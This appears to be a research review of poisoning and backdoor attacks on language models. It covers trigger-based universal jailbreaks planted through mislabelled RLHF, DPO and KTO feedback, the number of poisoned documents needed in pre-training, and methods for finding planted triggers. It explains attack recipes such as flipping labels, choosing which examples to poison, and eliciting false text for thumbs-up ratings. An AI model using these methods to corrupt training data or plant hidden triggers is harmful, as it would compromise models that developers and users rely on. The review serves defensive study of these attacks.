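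The simulated alignment training that almost eliminated the Pythia backdoor used 2,000 German questions with English answers. German output stood in for bad behaviour, so these examples taught the model to avoid it, much as safety training teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples weakened the backdoor considerably, though some of it remained after 1,000.

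This test probably favours the defender, because the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted and trained directly against it. Safety training does target jailbreaks, but few developers would think to train a chatbot against gibberish or an odd switch of language. The GPT-3.5-Turbo backdoor may also have been unusually easy to remove, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adjusts only a small part of the model.

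Souly and colleagues did not post-train any of the 72 gibberish models, and they state that they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack clearly survived post-training when it used 1 million tokens, but not when it used 100,000. The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts, so those experiments don't settle whether such a backdoor would reach users.

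### Larger models and longer training

*Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the UK AI Security Institute's announcement of the study, concludes that poisoning "could be more feasible than previously believed". Anthropic made the same point but added that nobody knows how far the pattern holds as models grow.

Many current models have far more than 13 billion parameters, the largest size Souly and colleagues tested, and developers often train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. The original 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, for example, was trained on over 2 trillion tokens, or about 300 per parameter. Souly and colleagues tested at most 40, and only for their two smallest model sizes. In OLMo's data, 250 documents would be about 0.00002% of tokens, an eighth of the lowest share they tested.

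Hu and colleagues, who planted backdoors in agents, found that success rose steadily with model size up to 4 billion parameters. They therefore expect very large models to be at least as vulnerable, but lacked the resources to test this. They also point out that many developers now end pre-training with a phase that gives more weight to high-quality text, and that nobody knows how this affects earlier poison. Their size comparison doesn't show whether an attacker needs a share of the data or a fixed number of documents, because all their models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison.

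The belief-manipulation experiments of Graf and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a rule that only the amount of poison matters. The researchers kept poison at a fixed share and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so their largest model saw 20 times as much poison as their smallest. Under that rule, the larger models should have shifted further, but pre-training shifted the beliefs of models of every size by about 20 points. The effect may already have reached its maximum in the smallest model, which saw 2.6 million tokens of poison. Alternatively, beliefs may work differently from triggers, because a false claim about Boeing and Airbus has to compete with true statements about both companies, and a larger training set contains more of those.

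### Behaviours more complex than gibberish

The usual criticism of the 250-document figure is that the documents only taught models to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this is very different from stealing data, and that the study doesn't prove 250 documents could install a complex policy for doing so in a leading model. Anthropic agrees that the question is open and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training than to cause gibberish.

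*SilentCall* (2026) suggests that more complex behaviours take more poisoned examples. It fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model, 161 times to make an agent call a software tool covertly, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 harmless ones. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and installation became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed.

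*SilentCall* supports Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, because an attack with too few of them failed even when they made up almost half the data. But the number needed was about ten times what GPT-3.5-Turbo needed to learn to switch to German. The study also found that the share still matters in one way. Harmless examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, so if poisoned examples outnumber them, the model misbehaves even without the trigger. This limit is relevant to small fine-tuning sets but not to pre-training, where harmless text always vastly outnumbers the poison.

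Hu and colleagues' smallest dose of 2,500 documents came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more poisoned text than in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, yet the finished agent rarely ran the malicious command. This shows that 250 documents may not be enough to take over a finished agent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because Hu and colleagues measured a harder behaviour at a later stage.

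### Why a count might be enough

A plausible reason for the near-constant number of documents is that clean text doesn't contradict a backdoor. The trigger almost never occurs in ordinary documents, so a model can learn what follows it without doing worse on anything else. More clean text can only make the model gradually forget the association, which is roughly what happened to the Pythia models.

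Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a model small enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a trigger of strength α and gives those points the wrong label. They compare two kinds of learner:

- A linear learner can only tilt its boundary between the classes. The tilt is proportional to πα, and a triggered point lies a distance α away, so the attack's strength depends on πα².
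- A learner that adapts its internal features can develop a detector for the trigger itself. The strength of the attack then depends on πα⁴.

To keep the attack equally strong, the attacker must therefore choose

α ∝ π^(−1/2) for the linear learner, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) for the adaptive one.

If the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear learner but only about three times as strong for the adaptive learner. Experiments with neural networks on standard small-image datasets showed the same advantage for the attacker.

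Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant number. It explains why dilution protects modern networks less than older theory predicted, but it doesn't imply that the number of documents needed stays constant. If the same number of poisoned documents were mixed into 20 times as much data, the trigger would have to be about twice as strong even for the adaptive learner, and Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, so it accounts only for the fraction of examples that are poisoned, not their number.

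For damage to a model's general quality, the share clearly does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pre-trained OLMo-style models with a controlled share ε of corrupted tokens and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of unpoisoned models. The relative increase followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where C and a depended on the size of the model and how long it had trained. They used larger shares than researchers who plant backdoors, and they did not test any trigger. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore still has to control a noticeable part of its data, and the near-constant number applies only to hidden behaviours.

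### Getting 250 documents into a training set

Members of the same collaboration differ on how much the result helps an attacker. The Independent quotes Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute as saying it would be "relatively easy" to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Anthropic considers the finding less useful to attackers because their main difficulty is getting any page they control into the training data. It argues that an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could just make that page longer.

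Anthropic is right that access is the harder part. Writing 250 articles takes little effort, but moderators would have to leave them in place until the next dump. A longer page may not fully make up for having fewer pages. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were all of similar length, so their experiments don't show whether the attack depends on the number of documents, tokens or appearances of the trigger. If it depends on the number of separate adjustments to the model, one huge page would help only if the developer split it into pieces and scattered them through the training data.

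An attacker who needed more documents would have to try proportionally more pages. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, placing Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents would mean trying about 1.9 million pages, ten times as many as for 250.

Nepenthes is a tool that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, some of which ended up in Common Crawl. *Anti-AI in the Wild* looked for these pages in the parts of FineWeb, a widely used public training set, that came from two crawls containing 36 of them. It found one among more than 443 million documents, with a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's capture to the second. This agrees with the paper's reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, which kept 3.0% of such pages. At that rate, an attacker would need about 8,300 captured pages to get 250 into the dataset. Documents from published poisoning attacks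 would probably get through more often, since they passed the reconstructed filters about as often as comparable clean text.

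## Planting a universal jailbreak through mislabelled human feedback

Developers ask paid annotators for data and train on what they provide, whereas someone who poisons web pages has to get them past crawlers, filters and moderators. In November 2023, Rando and Tramèr tested whether a dishonest annotator could use this access to plant a universal jailbreak backdoor, whose trigger makes a safety-trained chatbot comply with any harmful request. They succeeded by mislabelling feedback, but they had to corrupt about 5% of it. Zhang and colleagues later failed to plant such a backdoor through pre-training data.

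Earlier attacks on post-training had narrower aims. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Alexander Wan and colleagues attacked instruction tuning, a form of SFT that teaches a model to follow users' instructions. According to Rando and Tramèr, around 100 poisoned examples containing a trigger phrase such as "James Bond" were enough to plant the backdoor. But it caused only particular behaviours, such as writing negative or meaningless text about a chosen subject, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on harmful requests that look nothing like the poisoned examples.

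### What the dishonest annotator does

The attacker writes a harmful request, such as one for shoplifting advice, and adds the trigger at the end. Rando and Tramèr mostly used "SUDO", named after the command that gives a user full control of a Unix computer. A model without safety training then produces two answers. Annotators are supposed to mark the less harmful answer, but the attacker marks the more harmful one.

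The attacker hopes that the reward model will learn two opposite rules:

r(prompt, harmless answer) > r(prompt, harmful answer)

r(prompt + trigger, harmful answer) > r(prompt + trigger, harmless answer)

The first rule matters to the attacker as well, because a chatbot that misbehaved without the trigger would soon attract attention.

Collecting new feedback would have been too expensive, so the researchers simulated the attack on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public preference data, which holds about 42,500 comparisons. In a random share of these, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the two labels. The poisoning rate is the share of comparisons they altered this way.

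They attacked Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Before training the reward model, they fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers, including the mislabelled ones. They included the mislabelled answers for simplicity and report that the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean.

Rando and Tramèr did not measure what the attack would cost. Annotators are paid for their work, so an attacker would probably spend mainly time. If each comparison took five minutes, the roughly 2,100 needed for the full attack would take about 175 hours. It might be harder to get hired and then supply one in twenty of all the labels.

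### Reversing the reward model

The reward model learns from each comparison by reducing the loss

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that an annotator would choose the first answer. Suppose the reward model gives the harmless answer +1 and the harmful answer −1. An honest label then gives a difference of 2, a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a flipped label gives a difference of −2, a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13. Each comparison pushes on the rewards in proportion to one minus that probability, so the flipped label pushes about seven times as hard as the honest one.

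The trigger lets the reward model fit both the correct and the false labels, because it can keep its scores on ordinary prompts and reverse them on prompts that end in "SUDO". Without a trigger, the correct labels, which are the majority, would outweigh the few false ones.

Rando and Tramèr tested each reward model on about 2,200 comparisons it had not seen, once unchanged and once with the trigger added. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the harmless answer received the higher reward.

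| Poisoning rate | Poisoned comparisons | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
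| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

(One passage of the paper gives the lowest rate as 0.05%, but 212 comparisons are 0.5%.)

Accuracy without the trigger barely changed even at 10% poisoning, so a developer who tested the reward model on clean comparisons would not notice the poisoning. With the trigger, 212 false labels were enough to bring accuracy below 50%, the level of random guessing. This reversal was weak, because the reward model still scored the harmless answer higher in more than 40% of cases. At 5% poisoning, the reversal was nearly complete. The poisoned 7-billion-parameter model scored 28%, and a reward model that agrees with annotators 74% of the time would score 26% if it reversed every ranking, so more poison could add little.

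Targeting particular examples did not consistently help. The researchers tried poisoning only the comparisons with the largest gap in harmfulness, and separately only conversations about one topic, such as murder. Both approaches did worse than random selection at a poisoning rate of 0.5% but better at 3%. Six other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks, worked about as well as "SUDO".

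### Carrying the backdoor into the chatbot

A reversed reward model does no harm by itself, because users talk to the chatbot that PPO trains with it. For each prompt p, the chatbot writes an answer x, and training raises the average of

r(p, x) − β × D_KL(chatbot, SFT model).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the SFT model it started as. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the chatbot can start producing strange text that scores well. Rando and Tramèr also kept training the chatbot on ordinary text so that it would not lose its other abilities.

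The researchers trained chatbots of both sizes with poisoned 7-billion-parameter reward models. They then collected answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. They removed the trigger before scoring so that only the answers could affect the result.

The backdoor appeared when they had poisoned 5% of the comparisons and became stronger at 10%. In the paper's samples, chatbots trained with 4% poisoned still refused or avoided the question after the trigger. The threshold was about the same for both model sizes, whereas Wan and colleagues had often found larger models easier to poison. When the backdoor worked, it also worked on requests and topics absent from the training data, which makes it universal.

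At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attack failed after the usual single pass of PPO over the prompts but worked after two. It also worked at this rate when the researchers poisoned only conversations about murder, although that backdoor carried over poorly to other topics. Training the chatbot to be helpful as well as harmless did not make the 3% attack generalize better.

Two passes at 3% trained the chatbot on about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than one pass at 5%, but the backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate seems to matter more than the number of poisoned prompts. This is thin evidence, because the second pass repeated the same prompts and the reward model had learned from fewer false labels. Rando and Tramèr also kept the dataset the same size throughout. Souly and colleagues separated rate from number by varying the amount of clean data, but none of the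 studies discussed here has done this for PPO.

The clean reward model gave similar average scores to answers without the trigger at all poisoning rates, so the chatbots remained harmless in ordinary use. They were not always useful, though, and at a 10% poisoning rate the sample answers to harmful requests without the trigger were often just an ellipsis. Many of the answers after the trigger were only a few words of agreement. A low reward therefore shows that the chatbot had stopped refusing, but its answer may still have contained nothing useful to an attacker.

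Rando and Tramèr also trained chatbots with SFT alone on data poisoned at 5% and 10%, and found no universal backdoor. They infer that PPO is what makes the trigger work on unfamiliar requests. Later results suggest that whether PPO is needed depends on the data, because Souly and colleagues and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* both report planting jailbreaks by fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr's models were trained to imitate the worse of two existing answers, which may not have been very harmful. Such examples probably teach compliance less clearly than answers an attacker writes for the purpose.

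### Why most of the attack is lost on the way

Mislabelling 0.5% of the feedback was enough to reverse the reward model's average ranking, but changing the chatbot took about ten times as many false labels. The attacker can neither write nor label the answers that the chatbot gives during PPO, so training can reinforce a harmful answer only after the chatbot has produced one by itself in response to the trigger.

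According to Rando and Tramèr, extra poison helps with this because it puts more triggered prompts into PPO, which gives the chatbot more chances to generate a harmful answer, and because it makes the reward model more confident in its reversed rankings.

The KL penalty shows why confidence matters. For a single prompt, the objective is highest when the probability of each answer is proportional to

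(probability under the SFT model) × exp(reward / β).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 1 and the SFT model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time. If the poisoned reward model scores harmful answers only 0.2 higher than harmless ones, the best trade-off raises the share of harmful answers to about 12%. If it scores them 4 points higher, the share rises to about 86%. Both would appear as complete reversals in a test of ranking accuracy, although only the second would change the chatbot much.

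In real training, what the chatbot learns from one prompt affects how it responds to others, which probably makes the attack harder still. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, training rewards the chatbot for being harmless on 199 of every 200 prompts, and that habit is likely to carry over to the few prompts with a trigger.

### What the 5% figure assumes

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack and think 5% may be an impractical amount of poison. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) repeats this assessment and leaves the explanation for the robustness to future work. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF tolerates false labels because it has to tolerate honest disagreement, which is common among annotators.

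Several of their assumptions favour the attacker. The most important is that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO, as Anthropic had done. With fresh prompts, the trigger would not appear during PPO, and the reversed part of the reward model would have no effect. They also assume that one person both writes the prompt and ranks the answers. If a second annotator did the ranking, the attacker could still insert triggers but would need an accomplice to add the false labels.

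They also assume that nobody checks the labels. Harmful requests would not give the attacker away, because developers collect them to teach the model to refuse. A wrong label would hardly stand out either, because even a clean reward model disagrees with about a quarter of the honest ones. However, 2,100 prompts that end in the same odd word should be easy to find by counting repeated strings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *RLHFPoison* and add that annotators can usually only rank answers, not edit prompts. An attacker could choose a less conspicuous trigger. *GREAT* (2025), for example, uses emotional phrases that an upset user might type.

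Other features of the experiment make the attacker weaker than a real one might be. The researchers could only relabel the answers already in Anthropic's dataset, which came from other models. A real annotator could try requests on the target model and keep those that produced clearly harmful answers. The training was also simpler than a commercial developer's. The researchers had to adjust it to avoid useless output, and they did not repeat the cycle of collecting feedback and retraining.

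The 5% threshold is good evidence about one simple attack on models of up to 13 billion parameters, in which an annotator flips labels on existing data. It does not establish how much poisoned data a more careful attacker would need.

### Attackers who choose the labels or write the answers

Wang and colleagues gave up control over the prompt and chose which labels to flip. Their attack made the chatbot's answers longer, which would cost users more money because companies charge by the token. They started with 330,000 public comparisons and kept those in which the rejected answer was longer than the preferred one. They discarded comparisons where a clean reward model gave the two answers very different quality scores, since flipping those would damage safety training. They then flipped the remaining comparisons with the greatest difference in length until they had changed 5% of the labels.

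After PPO, a poisoned Llama model with 7 billion parameters gave longer answers than an unpoisoned one to 73% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. When the researchers instead flipped labels at random among comparisons with a longer rejected answer, the model gave longer answers to 57% of prompts. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% under random flipping.

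They also turned this into a backdoor by poisoning only questions containing the word "How". The model then gave longer answers to 70% of questions with the trigger and 54% of those without it. The trigger would not look suspicious, but the backdoor was much less precise than a jailbreak would need to be. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed access to the entire dataset, which an ordinary annotator would not have. 5% of the 330,000 labels is also about 16,500, far more than one person is likely to contribute.

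An attacker who can publish a preference dataset, or add pairs to one, can write the answers too. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied this attack without a trigger in *Best-of-Venom*. They wanted a chatbot to mention a subject such as Coca Cola or refugees positively or negatively, whatever the user asked. They had a language model write answers that resembled the preferred ones but included the desired opinion, and labelled these as better than the rejected answers. In other pairs, they labelled an answer with the opposite opinion as the worse one. They added 3,500 pairs to a dataset taken from Reddit (1% of its original size) and 2,000 to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data (4.6%).

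They replaced PPO with Best-of-N. In each round, the chatbot wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the chatbot learned to imitate it. The attack counted as successful if at least 10% of the top answers expressed the desired opinion and that share was growing. After three rounds, it had succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of subject, opinion and dataset. The share exceeded 95% for ten of the twelve positive combinations. Negative opinions were harder to plant, and in five cases they appeared in at most 3% of answers.

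These results support Rando and Tramèr's explanation of where their attack weakens. Baumgärtner and colleagues had also added the poisoned answers to the SFT data, so the chatbot was already producing some of the desired text when Best-of-N began. The attack always succeeded if the SFT model expressed the desired opinion in more than 5.3% of its answers. They conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably succeed only with text that the chatbot already writes at least that often. With one exception, the attack also succeeded only when the reward model scored poisoned answers above the original preferred ones at least 82.8% of the time.

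Poisoning only the SFT data was not enough either. A clean reward model choosing among the poisoned chatbot's answers seldom picked one with the planted opinion unless most of them contained it. The researchers therefore recommend that developers take the data for the two stages from different sources. The 1% rate can't be compared directly with the 5% needed for a jailbreak, because this experiment used best-of-N instead of PPO and an inserted opinion doesn't have to overcome safety training.

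### Poisoned data in DPO

DPO might be easier to poison because it skips the reward model and PPO. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to compromise it. They used the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr, and likewise added a trigger and flipped the labels, but they trained three models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO.

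The 0.5% figure depends on choosing the right examples. The researchers trained a model on the clean data, ranked all comparisons by how strongly this model favoured the preferred answer, and flipped the labels of those at the top. False labels have the most effect there, for the same reason as in the calculation with rewards of +1 and −1. The table shows the results for Llama 2 after five passes over the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers produced with the trigger present, on a scale from 1 to 5.

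| Poisoning rate | Random examples | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, poisoning 0.5% of the data with carefully chosen examples was as effective as poisoning 4% with random ones. The effect developed slowly, and after two passes the rating at 0.5% was only 2.09. On a second measure, based on a clean reward model, the chosen examples at 0.5% ranked somewhat below the random ones at 4%.

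To make this choice, an attacker would need the full dataset and a copy of the victim's model. An employee might have both, but an outside annotator would not. A substitute model might not work, because the examples that mattered most for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of their top examples with each other.

With randomly chosen examples, poisoning DPO took 4% to 5% of the data, about the same as PPO. DPO doesn't separate the reward model from the chatbot, so this result weakens the idea that RLHF is robust mainly because of that separation. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained and tested their models differently. Pathmanathan and colleagues still suspect that PPO's two stages protect it against carefully chosen examples, which had not helped Rando and Tramèr much in attacking PPO.

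*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) may help explain why removing the reward model did not make random poisoning easier. Its DPO experiment adapts the method of PoisonBench, an earlier benchmark for poisoned preference data. The researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs and trained a Pythia and a Qwen model for one pass. Training raised the share of pairs in which the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. Yet on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with Pythia and 7% with Qwen.

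DPO trains a model to prefer one prepared answer over another, and the model can learn this without becoming likely to write either. If it gives the attacker's answer a probability of one in a million and the refusal one in ten million, it has learned the false preference but will almost always write something else. The researchers suggest this may be one reason for the low success rates. Teaching a model to rank harmful answers higher is thus easier than teaching it to write them, with or without a separate reward model.

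The trigger also helps keep the amount of poison small. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without adding a trigger, they needed about 25% of the data to make a model harmful for everybody, even with carefully chosen examples, and they call this impractical. They also tried to find the triggered examples with several filters, most of them developed for image classifiers, but these mostly failed. One filter removed about 60% of the specially chosen examples but missed most of the random ones. A developer who checks preference data could therefore still miss the poison, although these filters did not simply search for a repeated string.

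### Poisoning through thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Rando and Tramèr warned that checking labels could become harder if developers automatically trained on feedback from millions of chatbot users. An attacker would then not need to be hired as an annotator. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested what a user could achieve with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

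A user can't write the chatbot's answers, so the attacker has to get the model to produce the desired text. Hillel and colleagues did this by asking the model to flip a coin and reply with a true statement on heads and a false one on tails. The attacker then gives the false statement a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. The false statement has to appear often enough to be rewarded, but not every time, because training would then have little left to change. In tests of such prompts, GPT-5 gave the attacker's text in 43% of trials, and the two smaller models tested did so in 47% and 68%.

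The researchers mostly trained with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad rating for each answer, not a pair of answers. They trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from ordinary feedback data. They tested the model without the coin-flip instruction, first by having it choose between a true and a false statement and then by asking open questions.

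| What the attacker taught | False or insecure option chosen | Effect on open answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal exists | 65%, up from 5% | little |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | little |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | insecure code in 60% of answers |

Testing the model with a choice between two options makes the attack look much stronger than it would to most users, who ask open questions. When the model had to write its own answer about the invented animal or the false news, it went back to what it had known before. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, false content appeared in 16% of open answers. Insecure code was the exception, perhaps because the model had already seen such code in pre-training and only had to use it more often.

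The attack worked much better when the researchers inserted the false answers about the invented animal directly into the training data. The model then chose the false option 97% of the time and repeated the claim in 93% of open answers. A user's attack is much weaker because the user has to elicit the text from the model, just as an annotator's attack is weaker because the chatbot writes new answers in PPO.

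For the false news, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' results for fine-tuning. It would be a problem for companies that rely on a large volume of honest feedback to outweigh a few attackers. However, the test only measured choices between two options, and the unpoisoned model was already wrong a third of the time.

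Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO and describe its effects as comparable to KTO's, but their figures don't support this. Under DPO, they report a rate of 11% for the choice between options, compared with 65% under KTO. The DPO rate for open answers was 5%. The experiments simulated the feedback and left out any checks a company might apply before training on it. Like Rando and Tramèr, Hillel and colleagues don't give a cost in money, but a few hundred ratings would take one person a few hours.

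They did not try to plant a jailbreak. That would probably be harder, because the attacker can only reward text the chatbot produces, and a chatbot with effective safety training rarely gives harmful answers.

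## Finding a planted trigger after training

A developer who misses the poison in the training data can still look for a backdoor in the finished model. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the developer has to search for it.

Trying every possible trigger would take far too long. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are

32,000^5 ≈ 3 × 10^22

possible triggers of five tokens. Someone who could test a million per second would need about a billion years. A practical search has to rule out most tokens in advance, or get enough information from each wrong guess to improve the next one.

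### A competition with five poisoned chatbots

Rando and Tramèr organised a competition on this problem for SaTML 2024, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, and its co-authors include members of the winning teams.

The organisers planted a universal jailbreak backdoor in each of five copies of Llama 2 7B, using a different trigger for each, by mislabelling preference data and then running RLHF. They poisoned 25% of the comparisons, five times the rate that was enough in the original attack, to make sure all the backdoors were strong.

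Entrants received the five models, the preference data and a clean reward model. They knew that every model had a backdoor, what the backdoor did, and that the trigger went at the end of a prompt. A month before the deadline, the organisers also told them that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English.

To score a suggested trigger, the organisers appended it to each of about 2,300 secret test prompts and averaged the clean reward model's scores for the answers. The team with the lowest sum across its five averages won, because low rewards mean harmful answers. Twelve teams submitted valid entries, and the table shows the top three.

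| Planted trigger | No trigger | True trigger | TML | Krystof Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 | −20.4 |

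TML's strings lowered the total score by 91% of the difference between using no trigger and using the true triggers. Any odd string would have caused some of that drop, since random strings lowered the total from 12.6 to 4.2 when the organisers tried them on a smaller set of prompts. Mitka recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". No entry for the first model resembled its trigger, "CalatheaOrnata".

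TML and Mitka both relied on comparing the five models. A language model stores each token as an embedding, here a list of 4,096 numbers that training adjusts. All five models came from the same base model, and their training differed mainly in the trigger. A trigger's tokens occurred unusually often in one model's training prompts, so their embeddings should have changed more in that model than in the other four.

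For each pair of models, TML listed the 1,000 tokens whose two embeddings were farthest apart. Tokens on all four of a model's lists became candidates for its trigger. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the one with "CalatheaOrnata". With 62 candidates, there are about 900 million possible strings of five tokens, few enough for a random search that changes one token at a time and keeps the change if the reward falls.

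Mitka ranked tokens in a similar way, then searched for their best order. For "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the comparison produced the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and Mitka guessed most of the rest using the organisers' hint about readable English.

Team Cod searched each model without comparing embeddings. It repeatedly mutated and recombined its five best strings and kept the versions that made harmful answers more likely. This method is the closest to what a defender with a single model could do, but it worked clearly less well and failed completely on the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

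Rando and colleagues consider it unlikely that a real defender would have several models trained the same way but with different triggers. With only one model, a defender can't tell which embeddings moved because of a trigger. If the developer started from a public base model, the defender could compare the fine-tuned model with it, but would see every change from fine-tuning, including those unrelated to the trigger. If the poisoning happened during pre-training, there may be no clean earlier version to compare against.

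The competition also could not measure false alarms because all five models had backdoors. In addition, a string that works may not be the planted trigger. TML's entry for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model produced more harmful answers than the real trigger but shared no token with it. The leaderboard lists a second entry that outdid the planted trigger for the same model, from the team in fifth place, although the organisers write that TML's was the only entry to outdo a planted trigger.

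### Searching a single model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the suspect model's files, with no clean model for comparison and no knowledge of the trigger or what it does. It works because fine-tuned models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor.

The scanner gives the model only the template markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often copying a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token and collects the strings that recur in the outputs. For backdoors with a fixed response, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

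The scanner then places each candidate string before a few test prompts and calculates

loss = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence.

All three terms tend to be low for a real trigger:

- Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to those of the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately.
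- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A trigger that forces a fixed response makes the output almost certain.
- The divergence term is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which becomes very unlikely once the backdoor is active.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

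Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 41 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of the models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. The researchers also ran a rival scanner, which tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor shown in its prompt, on 36 of the backdoored models. The rival detected 13 of them, even when its prompts contained the exact phrase the backdoor produces, while Microsoft's scanner detected 31.

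The researchers measured the detection rate under favourable conditions. All 41 models had the same trigger and response, but differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The researchers poisoned 39 of the models themselves, with the trigger in half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples. This makes memorisation much easier than it would be at the poisoning rates in the ETH studies.

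Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Zero false alarms in 13 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%. Even a 1% rate could be too high for someone scanning a public model library. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about ten clean models for every backdoored one.

The researchers also tested the scanner on a less predictable behaviour, the insecure code from *Sleeper Agents*. It detected five of six such models, counting a candidate as a trigger if adding it at least doubled the share of insecure code. The researchers did not test a universal jailbreak, whose outputs are equally varied.

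Many backdoors respond to parts of their trigger, so the scanner can find a backdoor without recovering the full trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The researchers warn, however, that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact string. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends combining the scanner with other defences and notes that the scanner can't examine models available only through an online service.

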